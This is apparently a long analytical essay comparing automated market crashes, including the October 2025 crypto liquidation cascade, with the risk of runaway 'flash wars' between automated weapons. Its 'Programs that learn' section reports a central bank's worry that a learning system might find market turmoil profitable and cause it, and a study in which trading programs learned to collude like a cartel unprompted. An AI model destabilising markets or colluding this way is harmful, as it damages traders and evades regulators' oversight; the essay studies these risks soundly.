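Cryptocurrency platforms let people bet on prices with mostly borrowed money, and they close losing bets automatically. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and takes a position worth $10,000 in bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so shortly before that point the platform's software sells the position without anyone's approval. The sale pushes the price down, which may trigger the automatic sale of another trader's position.

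Whether such a chain dies out depends on how much each round of selling adds to the fall. If a 1% fall forces sales that lower the price by another 0.5%, and each later round is also half the size of the one before, the total fall is 2%. If each round is 0.9 times the last, the same 1% fall grows to 10%. In general, the total is the first fall multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the ratio of each round to the one before and is less than 1. Once *r* reaches 1, the fall continues until there are no positions left to close.

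The ratio also changes during a crash. If half the waiting buyers leave, the same forced sale moves the price about twice as far, so an *r* of 0.5 becomes 1. A chain of forced sales that used to fade out now runs to the end, even though no program has changed its rule.

A small flash crash happened on a single cryptocurrency exchange, GDAX, in June 2017. A multimillion-dollar sale pushed the price of ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, from $317.81 to $224.48. The drop triggered about 800 stop-loss orders and forced sales, and ether briefly traded at 10 cents. GDAX later compensated customers with its own money.

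In October 2025 a chain reaction spread through the whole cryptocurrency market. On Friday the 10th President Trump threatened large new tariffs on Chinese goods, and late that afternoon he announced an extra 100% tariff. By then the stock exchanges had closed for the weekend, with the S&P 500 down 2.7%, but cryptocurrency platforms never close. Bitcoin fell about 14%, from above $120,000 earlier in the day to below $105,000, and the steepest part of the drop took well under an hour. Many smaller coins lost more than half their value, and a few traded near zero on individual platforms.

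CoinGlass, a company that collects the platforms' figures, counted more than $19 billion of forced closures within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. This was the largest total CoinGlass had recorded, and it thought the true figure was higher because Binance, the biggest platform, published at most one forced closure a second.

Each platform had its own safeguards, and some of these spread the harm to other platforms. Platforms keep a reserve to cover the shortfall when they close a losing position too late. If the reserve isn't enough, the platform stays solvent by closing winning positions on the other side of the market, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. A trader might own bitcoin on one platform and bet against it on another, so that gains and losses cancel out. If the second platform closes the winning bet, the trader is left with an unprotected asset in a falling market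 and may have to sell it, which adds to the selling on the first platform.

Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while remaining close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders had used it as collateral, and Binance valued that collateral at the price on its own order book, so its software treated traders as nearly insolvent when, at other platforms' prices, they weren't. Critics blamed this for the severity of the crash. Binance, which had an obvious interest in the answer, replied that the wider market had reached its low about 15 minutes before the token's price broke down. If that timing is right, the token's fall can't have caused the main crash, though it still hurt holders. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it valued such tokens.

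Nobody could have halted trading on every platform at once. Each platform had a reason to stay open, because halting alone would have trapped its customers while prices moved elsewhere. The cascade ended when the weakest positions were gone and buyers found the prices attractive. Bitcoin was back above $110,000 within hours, but it did not regain its pre-crash level that autumn, and by late November it was far below the October low.

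This is a better model for a flash war than the 2010 crash in several respects. The automatic responses were real and ran without approval, each one helped to cause the next, and there was no common authority. An important difference from war is that the chain had a natural end, because a platform can't close the same position twice. Armed forces run out of ammunition too, but a government can send more. An attack also gives the other side a new reason to fight, whereas a forced sale only removes a trader.

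### Programs that learn

Most programs in these crashes followed rules that people had written. Trading firms are now adding systems that learn from data, including language models. Regulators worry that these systems will react alike because they come from a few suppliers or learn from the same data. If they all sold at once, there would be too few buyers.

In its October 2024 financial stability report, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times and possibly faster and more fragile under stress. Its evidence included the finding that funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed share funds took more than a year. In April 2025, the Bank of England's financial stability committee raised the possibility that a learning system might discover that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it.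 Neither body claimed that AI had yet caused a crash.

Experiments on whether language models follow the crowd in markets have given mixed results. In a 2025 paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave language models a task from an earlier study of financial professionals. Each participant has some private information about an asset, sees what others have done, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models followed the crowd less than the professionals had and relied more on their own information. But the researchers could get the models to follow the crowd when that was profitable by explicitly telling them to maximize profit. The result therefore depends on the instructions, and in a real market each firm would write its own.

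Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied simpler programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs learned to trade less aggressively against each other and share the profits, as members of a cartel would, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Systems that adapt to each other over many rounds may therefore settle into restraint as well as the escalation people usually fear. But the trading programs learned restraint through an enormous number of repetitions, and opposing weapons would have few chances to practice.

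### Which came first

The table sets the six later cases side by side.

| Event | What came first | What made it worse | Size and speed | How it ended | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Software fault | A mistaken repair | 37 shares moved over 10% within 45 minutes | Knight stopped its own program | Mainly Knight |
| US Treasury bonds, 2014 | Nothing identified | Few waiting offers; programs buying as prices rose | Price up about 1.4% in six minutes | Prices turned back with no halt | Buyers near the peak |
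| US shares and funds, 2015 | Worldwide selling | Missing buyers; probably the halts | SPY down 7.8% by 9:35 | Buyers returned, in some funds after repeated halts | Investors who sold at any price |
| Sterling, 2016 | Heavy selling at a quiet hour | Dealers leaving; perhaps a futures halt | Down about 9%, mostly in under a minute | Dealers and buyers returned | Customers with stop-loss orders |
| European shares, 2022 | Typing error | Probably thin holiday trading | Stockholm down up to 8% in five minutes | The trader cancelled the order | Sellers near the low; Citigroup |
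| Cryptocurrencies, 2025 | Tariff news | Forced sales | Bitcoin down about 14%, many coins far more | Forced sales ran out | Traders with borrowed money |

Two of the six crashes began with a fault or a human error, and three with outside news or ordinary selling. Interaction among programs may have started the other, the Treasury episode, but the only reason to think so is that nobody found another cause. Such interaction much more often turned an existing disturbance into a crash. This evidence suggests that automated systems are more likely to widen a conflict than to start one from nothing, so a government worried about flash war should give the small incidents that could trigger these systems at least as much attention as the systems themselves.

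Recovery depended less on a common authority than the 2010 crash might suggest. Treasury bonds and the pound recovered within minutes even though nobody could halt the whole market, and in 2015 the halts seem to have delayed the recovery of some funds. Cryptocurrencies recovered least, but there had also been bad news about them that was still true the next day, so the lack of an authority may not be the reason. An authority clearly did affect the aftermath. A single exchange can decide which trades count, whereas banks had to negotiate among themselves what to count as the pound's lowest price, and each cryptocurrency platform chose whom to compensate.

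Prices recovered in these markets because low prices attract buyers who hope to profit. In a war, few people stand to profit from restoring peace in the middle of an exchange of attacks. The list is also biased toward recovery, because a sudden fall that doesn't reverse is called a crash and doesn't get into a collection like this one. Six quick rebounds, one of them incomplete, are therefore weak evidence of how often a runaway exchange between machines would correct itself.

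## Trading halts, cancelled trades and acts that cannot be undone

On 6 May 2010 the Chicago exchange halted trading in E-minis for everyone at once, and after the close the stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. No one could halt both sides of a war at once or undo what they had done. How much this difference matters for the analogy depends on what the halt and the cancellations achieved.

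### Five seconds in Chicago

The pause came from Stop Logic, the exchange's safeguard against a cascade of stop-loss orders. Before executing such orders, the exchange's software checks whether they would move the price outside a set range, and suspends trading if they would. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the range for the E-mini was six index points, or 24 price steps, in either direction, and the pause lasted five seconds. The price had just fallen six points in one second.

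During the pause, traders could enter, change or withdraw orders, but the exchange executed none. It then held an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Such an auction sets one price for all the waiting orders, usually the price at which the most contracts can change hands. Normal trading resumed after the auction.

Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 contracts at any price, and buyers are bidding for 200 at 1,056 and for 100 at each quarter-point step below. In normal trading, the sale uses up the bids at 1,056 and at the next eight steps, and the price drops to 1,054. If a pause gives other buyers time to bid for another 800 at 1,056, the auction after the pause can match all 1,000 contracts at that price, so the price doesn't fall.

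An auction also helps whoever bids first. In a falling market, the first buyer pays the highest price and often sees it drop further a moment later, so everyone has a reason to wait. In an auction, all buyers pay the same price, so nobody does worse by bidding early.

Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to make a decision, but at the pace of the previous few minutes, traders would have exchanged about four times as many contracts in that time as the remaining buyers were offering to take.

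CME Group said in a statement on 1 October 2010 that the pause started the rally by letting traders supply the missing orders. The timing supports this. The mutual fund's program was still selling as the price rose, so the big seller's departure can't explain the recovery. But this is a single case, and the software stops trading when the price is falling fastest, which may be close to the bottom anyway. The Treasury market turned around in 2014 without a pause. The pause probably ended the E-mini's fall, but nobody can say how much further the price would have fallen without it.

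The exchange also limited individual orders that afternoon. According to CME Group's earlier account, it accepted none for more than 2,000 E-minis and none to sell at more than 12 points below the last trade. Such limits catch typing errors but can't stop a fall made up of thousands of ordinary orders. A military that limited only the size of each automatic response would likewise be unable to stop an escalation made up of many small ones.

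### Why single shares kept falling

Nobody could pause trading in a share on every venue at once. Schapiro told the Senate that shares traded on 50 to 70 venues, depending on how one counted, and the exchanges had different rules for slowing or stopping trading. The market-wide halt was not triggered because it required the Dow to fall 10% from the previous close, and the Dow began to recover after falling 9.2%.

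The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders to sell went to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers, and the two shares reached their lows 83 and 104 seconds after the slowdowns. CME Group suggested that this rerouting was to blame, but in its own figures, 3M hit its low at 2:45:47, almost five minutes before the New York exchange slowed trading in it. Rerouting therefore explains only part of the damage, and a general lack of buyers probably explains much of the rest.

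Buyers could vanish and return very quickly. At a joint meeting of the regulators on 24 May, Gregg Berman of the SEC described a share for which the offers to buy fell almost to zero within five seconds. According to the minutes published by the SEC and CFTC (2010), the price seemed to stay at the level of the stub quotes for ten seconds or more, and then the bids rose as fast as they had fallen. A short pause on every exchange at once might have spared the people who sold in those seconds.

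### Annulling the worst trades

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed on the cancellations after the market had closed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. If a share was worth $50 at 2:40, a sale at $20.00 was cancelled, but someone who sold at $20.01 had no recourse under the rule and lost $29.99 a share.

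Schapiro told the Senate that the 60% threshold felt "quite arbitrary". Senator Jim Bunning called the cancellations a bailout for sellers who should have faced the results of their own orders. Schapiro also pointed out that cancellations discourage buyers, who are most needed in a falling market. Someone who buys at $15 during a panic, expecting the price to return to $50, helps to end the fall, but they have less reason to buy if the exchange may later cancel the trade. They can even end up worse off than if they had not bought. If they had already resold the shares at $18 and only the purchase was cancelled, they would owe shares they no longer had.

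That example requires a cutoff for cancelling trades between $15 and $18. Under the 60% rule, the cutoff for a $50 share would have been $20, which is too high. The example would work for a $40 share, whose cutoff would have been $16.

The Chicago exchange cancelled no E-mini trades. Its rules generally allowed it to review only trades outside a "no-bust range" of six points, the same range that triggered the Stop Logic pause. The pause thus prevented trades that the exchange might otherwise have had to cancel, and traders who bought E-minis within the range could expect to keep them.

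The exchanges could cancel trades because a trade is at first only a promise. Sellers of US shares had three business days to deliver them, and many of the trades of 6 May had still not settled on 10 May. For the most part, the exchanges were removing trades from the record before shares and money had changed hands.

### The rules in 2026

The exchanges' first remedy, which Schapiro described at the same hearing, was a five-minute pause in trading of any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, limit up-limit down (LULD), which prevents trades at extreme prices. It became permanent in 2019.

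Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes. The limit is 5%, so nobody may trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to $23.75, trading continues for 15 seconds. If nobody buys at that price and the seller doesn't withdraw the offer in that time, all exchanges stop trading the share for five minutes. Most smaller companies have a limit of 10%, and shares priced at $3 or less have wider limits.

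The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions in 2025 when a price reached its limit and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day. Most of the time, then, the price moved off its limit within the 15 seconds allowed and trading didn't pause. The committee, which consists of the exchanges and FINRA, sees no need to adjust the limits. Its counts measure how often the rule operates, so they can't be used to tell how many of those prices would have recovered without it.

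The rule limits how fast a price can fall, but not how far. Suppose a large company's share drops by a steady 1% a minute. Its five-minute average drops too, so the price stays roughly 3% below the average and never reaches the limit. After an hour, the share has lost about 45% of its value. A military pause that depended on the speed of escalation would likewise not be triggered if a war escalated slowly.

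The market-wide halt at a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has two further levels. According to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, a 13% fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These were the levels in March 2020, when several market-wide halts took place. The MWCB Working Group reviewed those halts and concluded that they appeared to calm the market and did no harm. This is more encouraging than August 2015, when halts in single funds seem to have delayed their recovery, but nobody can know how the market would have behaved in March 2020 without the halts.

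Exchanges now rely much less on cancelling trades. The rule in the Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) matches those of the other US exchanges. During the day, a trade within the price limits stands, with narrow exceptions such as a trade made after a halt or at a reference price that was plainly wrong. Someone who buys in a plunge can therefore be fairly sure of keeping the shares, which answers Schapiro's worry.

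Trading rules will be looser at night. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that major US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price limits for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., based on the day's closing price and the last price at 7:45 p.m. A share can trade from 20% below the lower of the two to 20% above the higher, so one that closed at $100 and stood at $110 that evening could trade between $80 and $132. Reaching a limit does not stop trading automatically, but the exchange that lists the share can order a halt, which lasts for the rest of the night. Since fewer people trade at night, this will test whether price limits work without a pause to bring buyers in.

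### A referee's five jobs

Managing a market crash involves several jobs that people tend to lump together. Someone has to see what is happening, stop everyone at once, decide what a normal price is, reverse the worst trades, and compensate people for the remaining losses. War lacks equivalents of these jobs to varying degrees.

Market regulators can see less of the trading they oversee than one might expect. When Schapiro testified, the SEC had no single record of share trading across the exchanges and was still piecing together 17 million trades from one hour of the afternoon. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* says that after a takeover in 2018, CME Group, a private company, could see most trading in US Treasury bonds and their futures, while no regulator could. The Chicago pause needed much less information, because the software had to watch only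 one order book. In a war, satellites can show outsiders large movements of troops and ships. But in an exchange of cyberattacks, each government sees mainly what hits its own networks, and a third country may know nothing about it. A pause would still be possible if both sides could watch the same small thing, such as whether any aircraft had crossed a particular line.

The largest gap in the analogy is that no one in a war has an exchange's power to stop everyone. An E-mini trade doesn't exist until the exchange's computer matches a buyer with a seller, so the exchange can stop trading by not matching them. A missile's owner can launch it using only its own computers. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it depends on governments to enforce one, and any of its five permanent members can veto the demand. A company that supplied both sides with satellite links could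 in theory cut them all off, but that wouldn't stop weapons built to work without a link, which are the ones people fear most.

A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive. A pause in a war gives leaders time to talk, but it might also do harm, because their forces can use the time to reload.

Markets get their reference price from recent trades, and every trader accepts the same arithmetic. Armed forces sometimes have an equivalent on the ground, such as a border or an old ceasefire line that both sides can return to. They have none for the normal level of hacking or harassment at sea, which each side counts differently. This is one reason the treaty pause that Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose would be hard to set. The stock exchanges could also all go back to 2:40, but two governments that blame each other for the first attack have no agreed moment to return to.

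### What cannot be reversed

Cancelling a trade leaves both traders roughly where they began, but deaths and the loss of a ship can't be undone. This makes a machine's mistake more serious in war. An attack that kills people also gives their government a new reason to strike back, even if the attack was an error.

As in a chain of forced sales, a small increase in that motive can lead to many more attacks, even if no single reply looks excessive. If anger over the dead raised the average reply from 0.8 of an attack to 0.9, the total number of attacks would double, from five to ten.

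Some hostile acts are reversible. In January 2016 Iran seized two US Navy boats that had strayed into its waters, then released the boats and their ten sailors the next day after phone calls between the two foreign ministers. Nobody had died, so there was little reason left to retaliate. Similarly, a cyberattacker who encrypts a network's files can undo at least part of the damage by handing over the key. Governments could therefore let automated systems respond on their own only with reversible acts, and require a person's approval for anything that destroys or kills. This would not be safe in every case. Jamming a drone's radio link is reversible, but in the border patrol that Scharre describes, the jamming permits the drone to open fire.

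A loss doesn't always lead to retaliation either. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed about 120 kilometers inside Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not fire back, and two days later India publicly blamed a technical malfunction and expressed regret. The missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody, which made restraint easier. But Pakistan's officers could not be sure it was unarmed while it was in the air, and a system built to retaliate automatically might have fired before they found out.

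### Hotlines, ceasefires and payment

Governments have partial substitutes for a referee, such as hotlines, which help each side learn what the other is doing. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying toward the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't take them for an attack on Egypt. But a hotline works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

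If both sides want a ceasefire, they can stop fighting without an authority that has the power to stop everyone. On 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting with aircraft, missiles and drones, a senior Pakistani officer called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time. They agreed that both countries would stop firing at 5 p.m. The fixed time mattered because it meant neither side had to stop first. Within hours, each accused the other of breaking the agreement, but it held.

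Paying compensation is the nearest a government can come to undoing a mistaken attack. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian boats in the Gulf, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. President Reagan expressed deep regret, but the United States never formally accepted legal responsibility. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 per victim.

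The money came more than seven years after the attack, so it cannot explain why the shooting did not start a wider war. Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting Iraq and accepted a UN ceasefire resolution two weeks after the attack. Some historians think its leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, the killing made them more willing to stop fighting, whereas the feedback loop would have led them to escalate. A government in a stronger position might have reacted very differently.

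All of these substitutes take minutes at best, and some take years, so none could interrupt two cyber defenses that attack each other thousands of times a minute. They could still help once the machines had done their first damage and leaders had to decide whether to continue, but how well they worked would depend on how many people had died by then.

### Who stops first

Leaders who wanted to stop would also face what Velez-Green's essay in Defense One calls a prisoner's dilemma, because without trust or some way to enforce a mutual halt, whoever stops first is vulnerable.

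The table shows a simple version of this, with invented numbers. Each hour, countries A and B choose whether to stop or continue. The first number in each cell is A's gain or loss in that hour, and the second is B's.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −5, +2 |
| A continues | +2, −5 | −3, −3 |

As in Brown, Gould and Hamilton's example, each side does better by continuing to fight, whatever the other does. So both continue and each loses 3 an hour, although they would both be better off if they both stopped.

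An exchange can force everyone to stop trading at the same time, so no trader stops while others carry on. India and Pakistan sought the same result by agreeing on a time for their ceasefire. The agreement left each side free to cheat, so each needed some further reason not to.

The prospect of more rounds can give both countries a reason to keep a truce. Suppose each promises to stop for as long as the other does, and to fight on indefinitely if the other cheats. A country that cheats gains 2 once but loses 3 in every hour that follows. If *q* is the chance that there will be another hour, the expected later loss is 3*q*/(1 − *q*), which is more than 2 whenever *q* is above 40%. Both then do better by keeping the promise. But they must be able to recognize cheating. If a third country's hackers attack A during the truce, A may blame B and start the exchange again.

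The game also changes if neither side gains by attacking a rival that has stopped. Velez-Green's label fits only if there is such a gain, which is doubtful in an accidental war, since neither government wanted the fight. Continuing alone would use up secret tools and bring international blame. Suppose the payoff for continuing alone is −1 instead of 2. A now does best to stop if B stops, but still does best to continue if B continues. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to do whatever the other does and would continue only for fear that the other will.

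In this version, A should stop if it thinks the chance that B will stop is more than two thirds. Better defenses lower that threshold. If A would lose 4 instead of 5 by stopping alone, it needs to be only more than 50% confident. If it would lose 3, no more than by fighting on, it has no reason to continue. Backups, spare networks and the ability to disconnect important systems could therefore help end a flash war as well as limit its damage. A hotline is meant to carry messages that make A more confident that B will stop, and these could also help end the war.

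Shorter pauses also reduce the risk. A country that pauses for one minute instead of an hour risks about a sixtieth as much, if the damage builds up evenly, and can see whether its rival responds. Assuming even damage is reasonable for many cyberattacks, which a victim can survive and then answer. The assumption fails for the two swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, where a side that holds its fire for a few seconds may lose its ability to fire back.

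## Do opposing weapons react to each other as trading programs do?

A pause or truce is needed only if the machines on the two sides start reacting to each other. The 2010 crash spread because trading programs were connected, so when one sold, others reacted within thousandths of a second. Without a similar connection, opposing weapons can still malfunction and kill the wrong people, but they can't escalate by themselves.

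### What connects traders and what connects enemies

All E-mini traders use the same exchange, which sends them the latest price and the waiting offers at almost the same moment. These arrive as numbers that need no interpretation, so a program that sells after the price falls two steps doesn't have to work out whether it really fell. The exchange's clock also settles which trade came first.

Opposing armed forces don't share a common data feed as trading programs do. Suppose a drone fires at an enemy's uncrewed patrol boat. The boat will fire back only if its sensors detect the shot, its software classifies the shot as an attack, the software locates the source, and its rules permit a reply. If each of these four steps works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, a reply follows only about 66% of the time. The attacker will also try to make every step fail.

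Signals between enemies are also harder to believe than signals between traders. A trader can fake an order, as Sarao did, but a completed trade means somebody has committed money. Scharre points out that Soviet officers in 1983 could have used the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched missiles. But a government that had launched them would have denied it, so Moscow would have learned nothing from a denial.

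In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that warning systems had tightly coupled the American and Soviet nuclear forces. Each side watched for signs that the other was preparing to attack and had to take precautions even when the signs were unclear. The other side's sensors picked up those precautions, which could lead to more precautions in return.

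People can interrupt such a chain, as Soviet leaders did in October 1973. During the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to deter Moscow from sending troops to Egypt. According to *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, Soviet leaders discussed the alert and decided not to respond with their own.

Some military machines respond directly to an opponent's machines. A radar reveals its position whenever it transmits, and an anti-radar missile can home in on the signal without further instructions. Some jammers detect a transmission and interfere with it before an operator could notice it. A radar can also trace an artillery shell's curved path back to the gun.

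Enemies in cyberspace use the same internet and much of the same commercial software. In June 2017 the malware NotPetya, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. The malware had spread from one enemy to the other, but no automatic counterattack followed.

### Secrecy works both ways

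Secrecy weakens automatic reactions, because a program can't respond to what it doesn't detect. Suppose two systems each answer every attack they recognize with 1.2 attacks, but recognize only 70% of attacks. Each attack then draws an average of 0.84 attacks in reply, so the fighting dies down. Trading programs lack this protection, because the exchange shows them every price change.

But concealment also makes it harder to tell a harmless act from a hostile one, and each false alarm can start a new chain of attacks. If each attack provokes an average of 0.84 further attacks, a chain that starts with one attack will average about six in total. Concealment can therefore shorten each chain but make chains more frequent.

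It also prevents the two sides from testing their systems together. Whether an exchange grows depends on both sides' rules, just as the price of the book about flies depended on both sellers' factors. A government might test its drones against copies of themselves and find that they answer each attack with an average of 0.9 attacks. Between two such fleets, each round trip multiplies the number of attacks by 0.81, so the exchange dies out. Against an enemy fleet that answers each attack with an average of 1.3, each round trip multiplies the number by 1.17, so the exchange grows.

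An enemy may also provoke a reaction on purpose. In June 1982 Israel flew decoy drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, where Syria had 19 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles. Syrian crews turned on their radars and fired at the decoys, which gave away their positions. Israeli aircraft and radar-homing missiles then destroyed most of the batteries within hours. Israel's missiles reacted to Syria's radars, but no loop developed because the batteries that would have responded had been destroyed. An attacker who understands the other side's reactions will usually aim for a one-sided result.

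### An illustration of growth

A simple model shows when an exchange would grow. It is only an illustration, since nobody has published such numbers for real weapons.

Suppose each side answers with *r* times the force it received. If A attacks with a force of 1, B replies with *r*, and A then answers with *r*². Each round trip therefore multiplies the force by *r*².

| Reply ratio *r* | Multiplier per round trip | Force after ten round trips |
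|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 38 |
| 1.3 | 1.69 | 190 |

If the two sides have different ratios, the multiplier is their product. A force that answers with 1.5 times what it received won't cause runaway growth against one that answers with 0.6 times, because the product is 0.9. One government can therefore prevent growth without the other's agreement by keeping its own ratio low enough, but this means leaving some attacks unanswered.

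The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found a similar condition for arms races, which he set out in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), published after his death. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament, they change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons. The terms with *a* and *b* represent restraint, mainly the cost of arming and people's weariness of it, and *g* and *h* represent standing grievances. The arms race levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, and otherwise it grows without limit.

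We can see why by holding *y* constant. Then *x* settles at (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so each extra unit of *y* eventually adds *k*/*a* units to *x*. Likewise, each extra unit of *x* eventually adds *l*/*b* units to *y*. The race is stable if the product of these two ratios is below 1, which is the condition in the simpler model. Grievances affect the level at which a stable race settles, but not whether it is stable. Two countries with no quarrel could have an unstable pair of systems, which would stay quiet only until an accident set them off.

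Speed doesn't appear in this condition either. If *k*, *l*, *a* and *b* all become a thousand times larger, the race runs a thousand times as fast, but a stable race stays stable. Faster weapons alone therefore don't make an exchange grow. The danger is that automation speeds up the reactions but not the restraints. Software can respond to an attack in milliseconds, while cost and weariness act slowly, through budgets and public opinion.

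Suppose two cyber defenses each start one new attack per second for every ten that the other has running, and never end the old ones. The number of attacks grows by 10% a second, or about 300-fold in a minute. If each attack instead ends by itself after five seconds, it provokes only half a new attack on average, so the exchange dies out. If each lasts 20 seconds, it provokes two, and the exchange grows. A short enough time limit can restrain the exchange as fast as the defenses react, and a government could build one into its own software without a treaty.

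The evidence for Richardson's equations is thin. Richardson tested them on the arms spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913 and found that the total grew faster as it got larger, as in an unstable race. But five annual totals give only four yearly changes, and many other curves would fit them. Richardson also warned that the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. This seriously limits how well they describe governments, but matters much less for software that follows a fixed rule.

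When people control the guns, the ratio can be well below 1. On 23 November 2010 North Korea fired about 170 shells at and around the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong. South Korean marines began firing back 13 minutes later and fired 80 shells, a ratio of just under 0.5. The shelling ended within about an hour. This is only one incident, and a count of shells doesn't measure what each side hit, but it shows that the ratio can be calculated when both sides' fire is known.

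### Who buys when the price falls?

Falling prices attract buyers, and because many of these buyers are programs, they can arrive as quickly as the selling did.

The closest equivalent in a fight is fear of further losses, but people need time to learn what they have lost. If they then want revenge, the reply ratio may rise with the damage instead of falling.

Destroying weapons also ends exchanges, as it did in the Bekaa Valley, and it works as fast as the weapons do. But it rewards the side that strikes hardest at the start, so a government that expects a fight to end this way has a reason to begin with a large attack.

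Programmers could try to add a rule that stops escalation, as buyers stop a fall in prices. A simple maximum wouldn't be enough. If both sides reply with 1.2 times the attacks they received, up to a maximum of 100, the exchange grows to 100 attacks each way and stays there. If the rule instead halves each reply once attacks exceed 100, the exchange drops below 100, the ratio of 1.2 applies again, and the attacks increase again. For the exchange to die out, the lower ratio has to stay in force until a person resets it. One side could build this kind of circuit breaker into its own weapons, and with a low enough ratio it would work even if the enemy had none.

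### Flight time, ammunition, range and approval

The model also leaves out physical limits that hardly exist in trading. A sell order costs almost nothing to send, arrives almost instantly and can go to an exchange anywhere.

In a hypothetical exchange between two warships 100 kilometers apart, anti-ship missiles take about seven minutes to arrive. One ship fires five, and each ship replies when the other's missiles arrive, with a salvo 1.2 times as large as the one before. If the ship that fired first has 96 launch cells, as many American destroyers do, it runs out of missiles during its seventh salvo, about 80 minutes after the first shot. The exchange would probably end sooner, because ships use many of their cells for defensive missiles and one of the two would probably be hit. A ship might also fire as soon as its radar detected the incoming missiles, which would shorten each round.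 Even so, commanders would usually have minutes between salvos to stop.

Longer distances give more time to react. When Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the drones took hours to arrive. Israel responded five days later with a much smaller strike.

Human approval slows an exchange further, and people can make useful decisions within seconds if they have a clear picture and a way to act on it. Scharre recounts an American attack on a suspected Serbian radar on 17 April 1999. An officer in an F-15E was steering the missile using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the image cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer diverted the missile into an empty field. When many missiles arrive at once, people can't do this for each one. Scharre compares the problem to chess, where a person can improve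 a computer's play in a slow game but adds nothing, and may do harm, with only 30 to 60 seconds for each move.

Missile defense is among the most automated parts of warfare, but it is unlikely to cause a flash war. An interceptor destroys a missile already in flight and doesn't attack the enemy's territory or launchers, so the enemy's systems usually have nothing new to respond to. The main danger is misidentifying a target and, for example, shooting down an aircraft with people on board.

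Cyber operations reach their targets almost instantly, and an attacker can use the same program many times, but the supply of usable attacks is still limited. A program that exploits a particular flaw works only on systems that have that flaw, and defenders may repair it once they have seen the attack. Breaking into a well-defended military network can take months of preparation. An automatic defense could strike back within seconds only where its operators had already prepared a way in, so a long exchange would use up these openings. Crude attacks that flood a network with traffic need less preparation but usually do less damage.

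| Type of force | Time for one reply | What runs out | Would a reply provoke another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defenses that strike back | Seconds or less, if prepared | Ways into the enemy's networks | Yes, if both sides automate |
| Armed drones at close range | Seconds | Ammunition and drones | Yes, if both sides automate |
| Missile defense | Seconds | Interceptors | Seldom |
| Artillery | Minutes | Shells, or guns in range | Yes, but people usually decide |
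| Warships firing missiles | Minutes | Missiles | Yes, but people usually decide |

A flash war is thus most plausible in cyberspace and between armed drones that patrol close to each other, the two settings in the scenarios by Velez-Green and by Altmann and Sauer. Ground and naval forces could join such a war later, but people would have more time to react to that part of it.

### Three Patriot incidents

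Accidents with automated weapons show which of these links already exist. In the two best-known accidents, American Patriot anti-aircraft batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

According to Scharre, a Patriot's software misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile on 24 March. The system that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed, a weakness the Army had seen in many exercises. The operator accepted the software's classification and approved the shot, which killed both of the jet's crew members.

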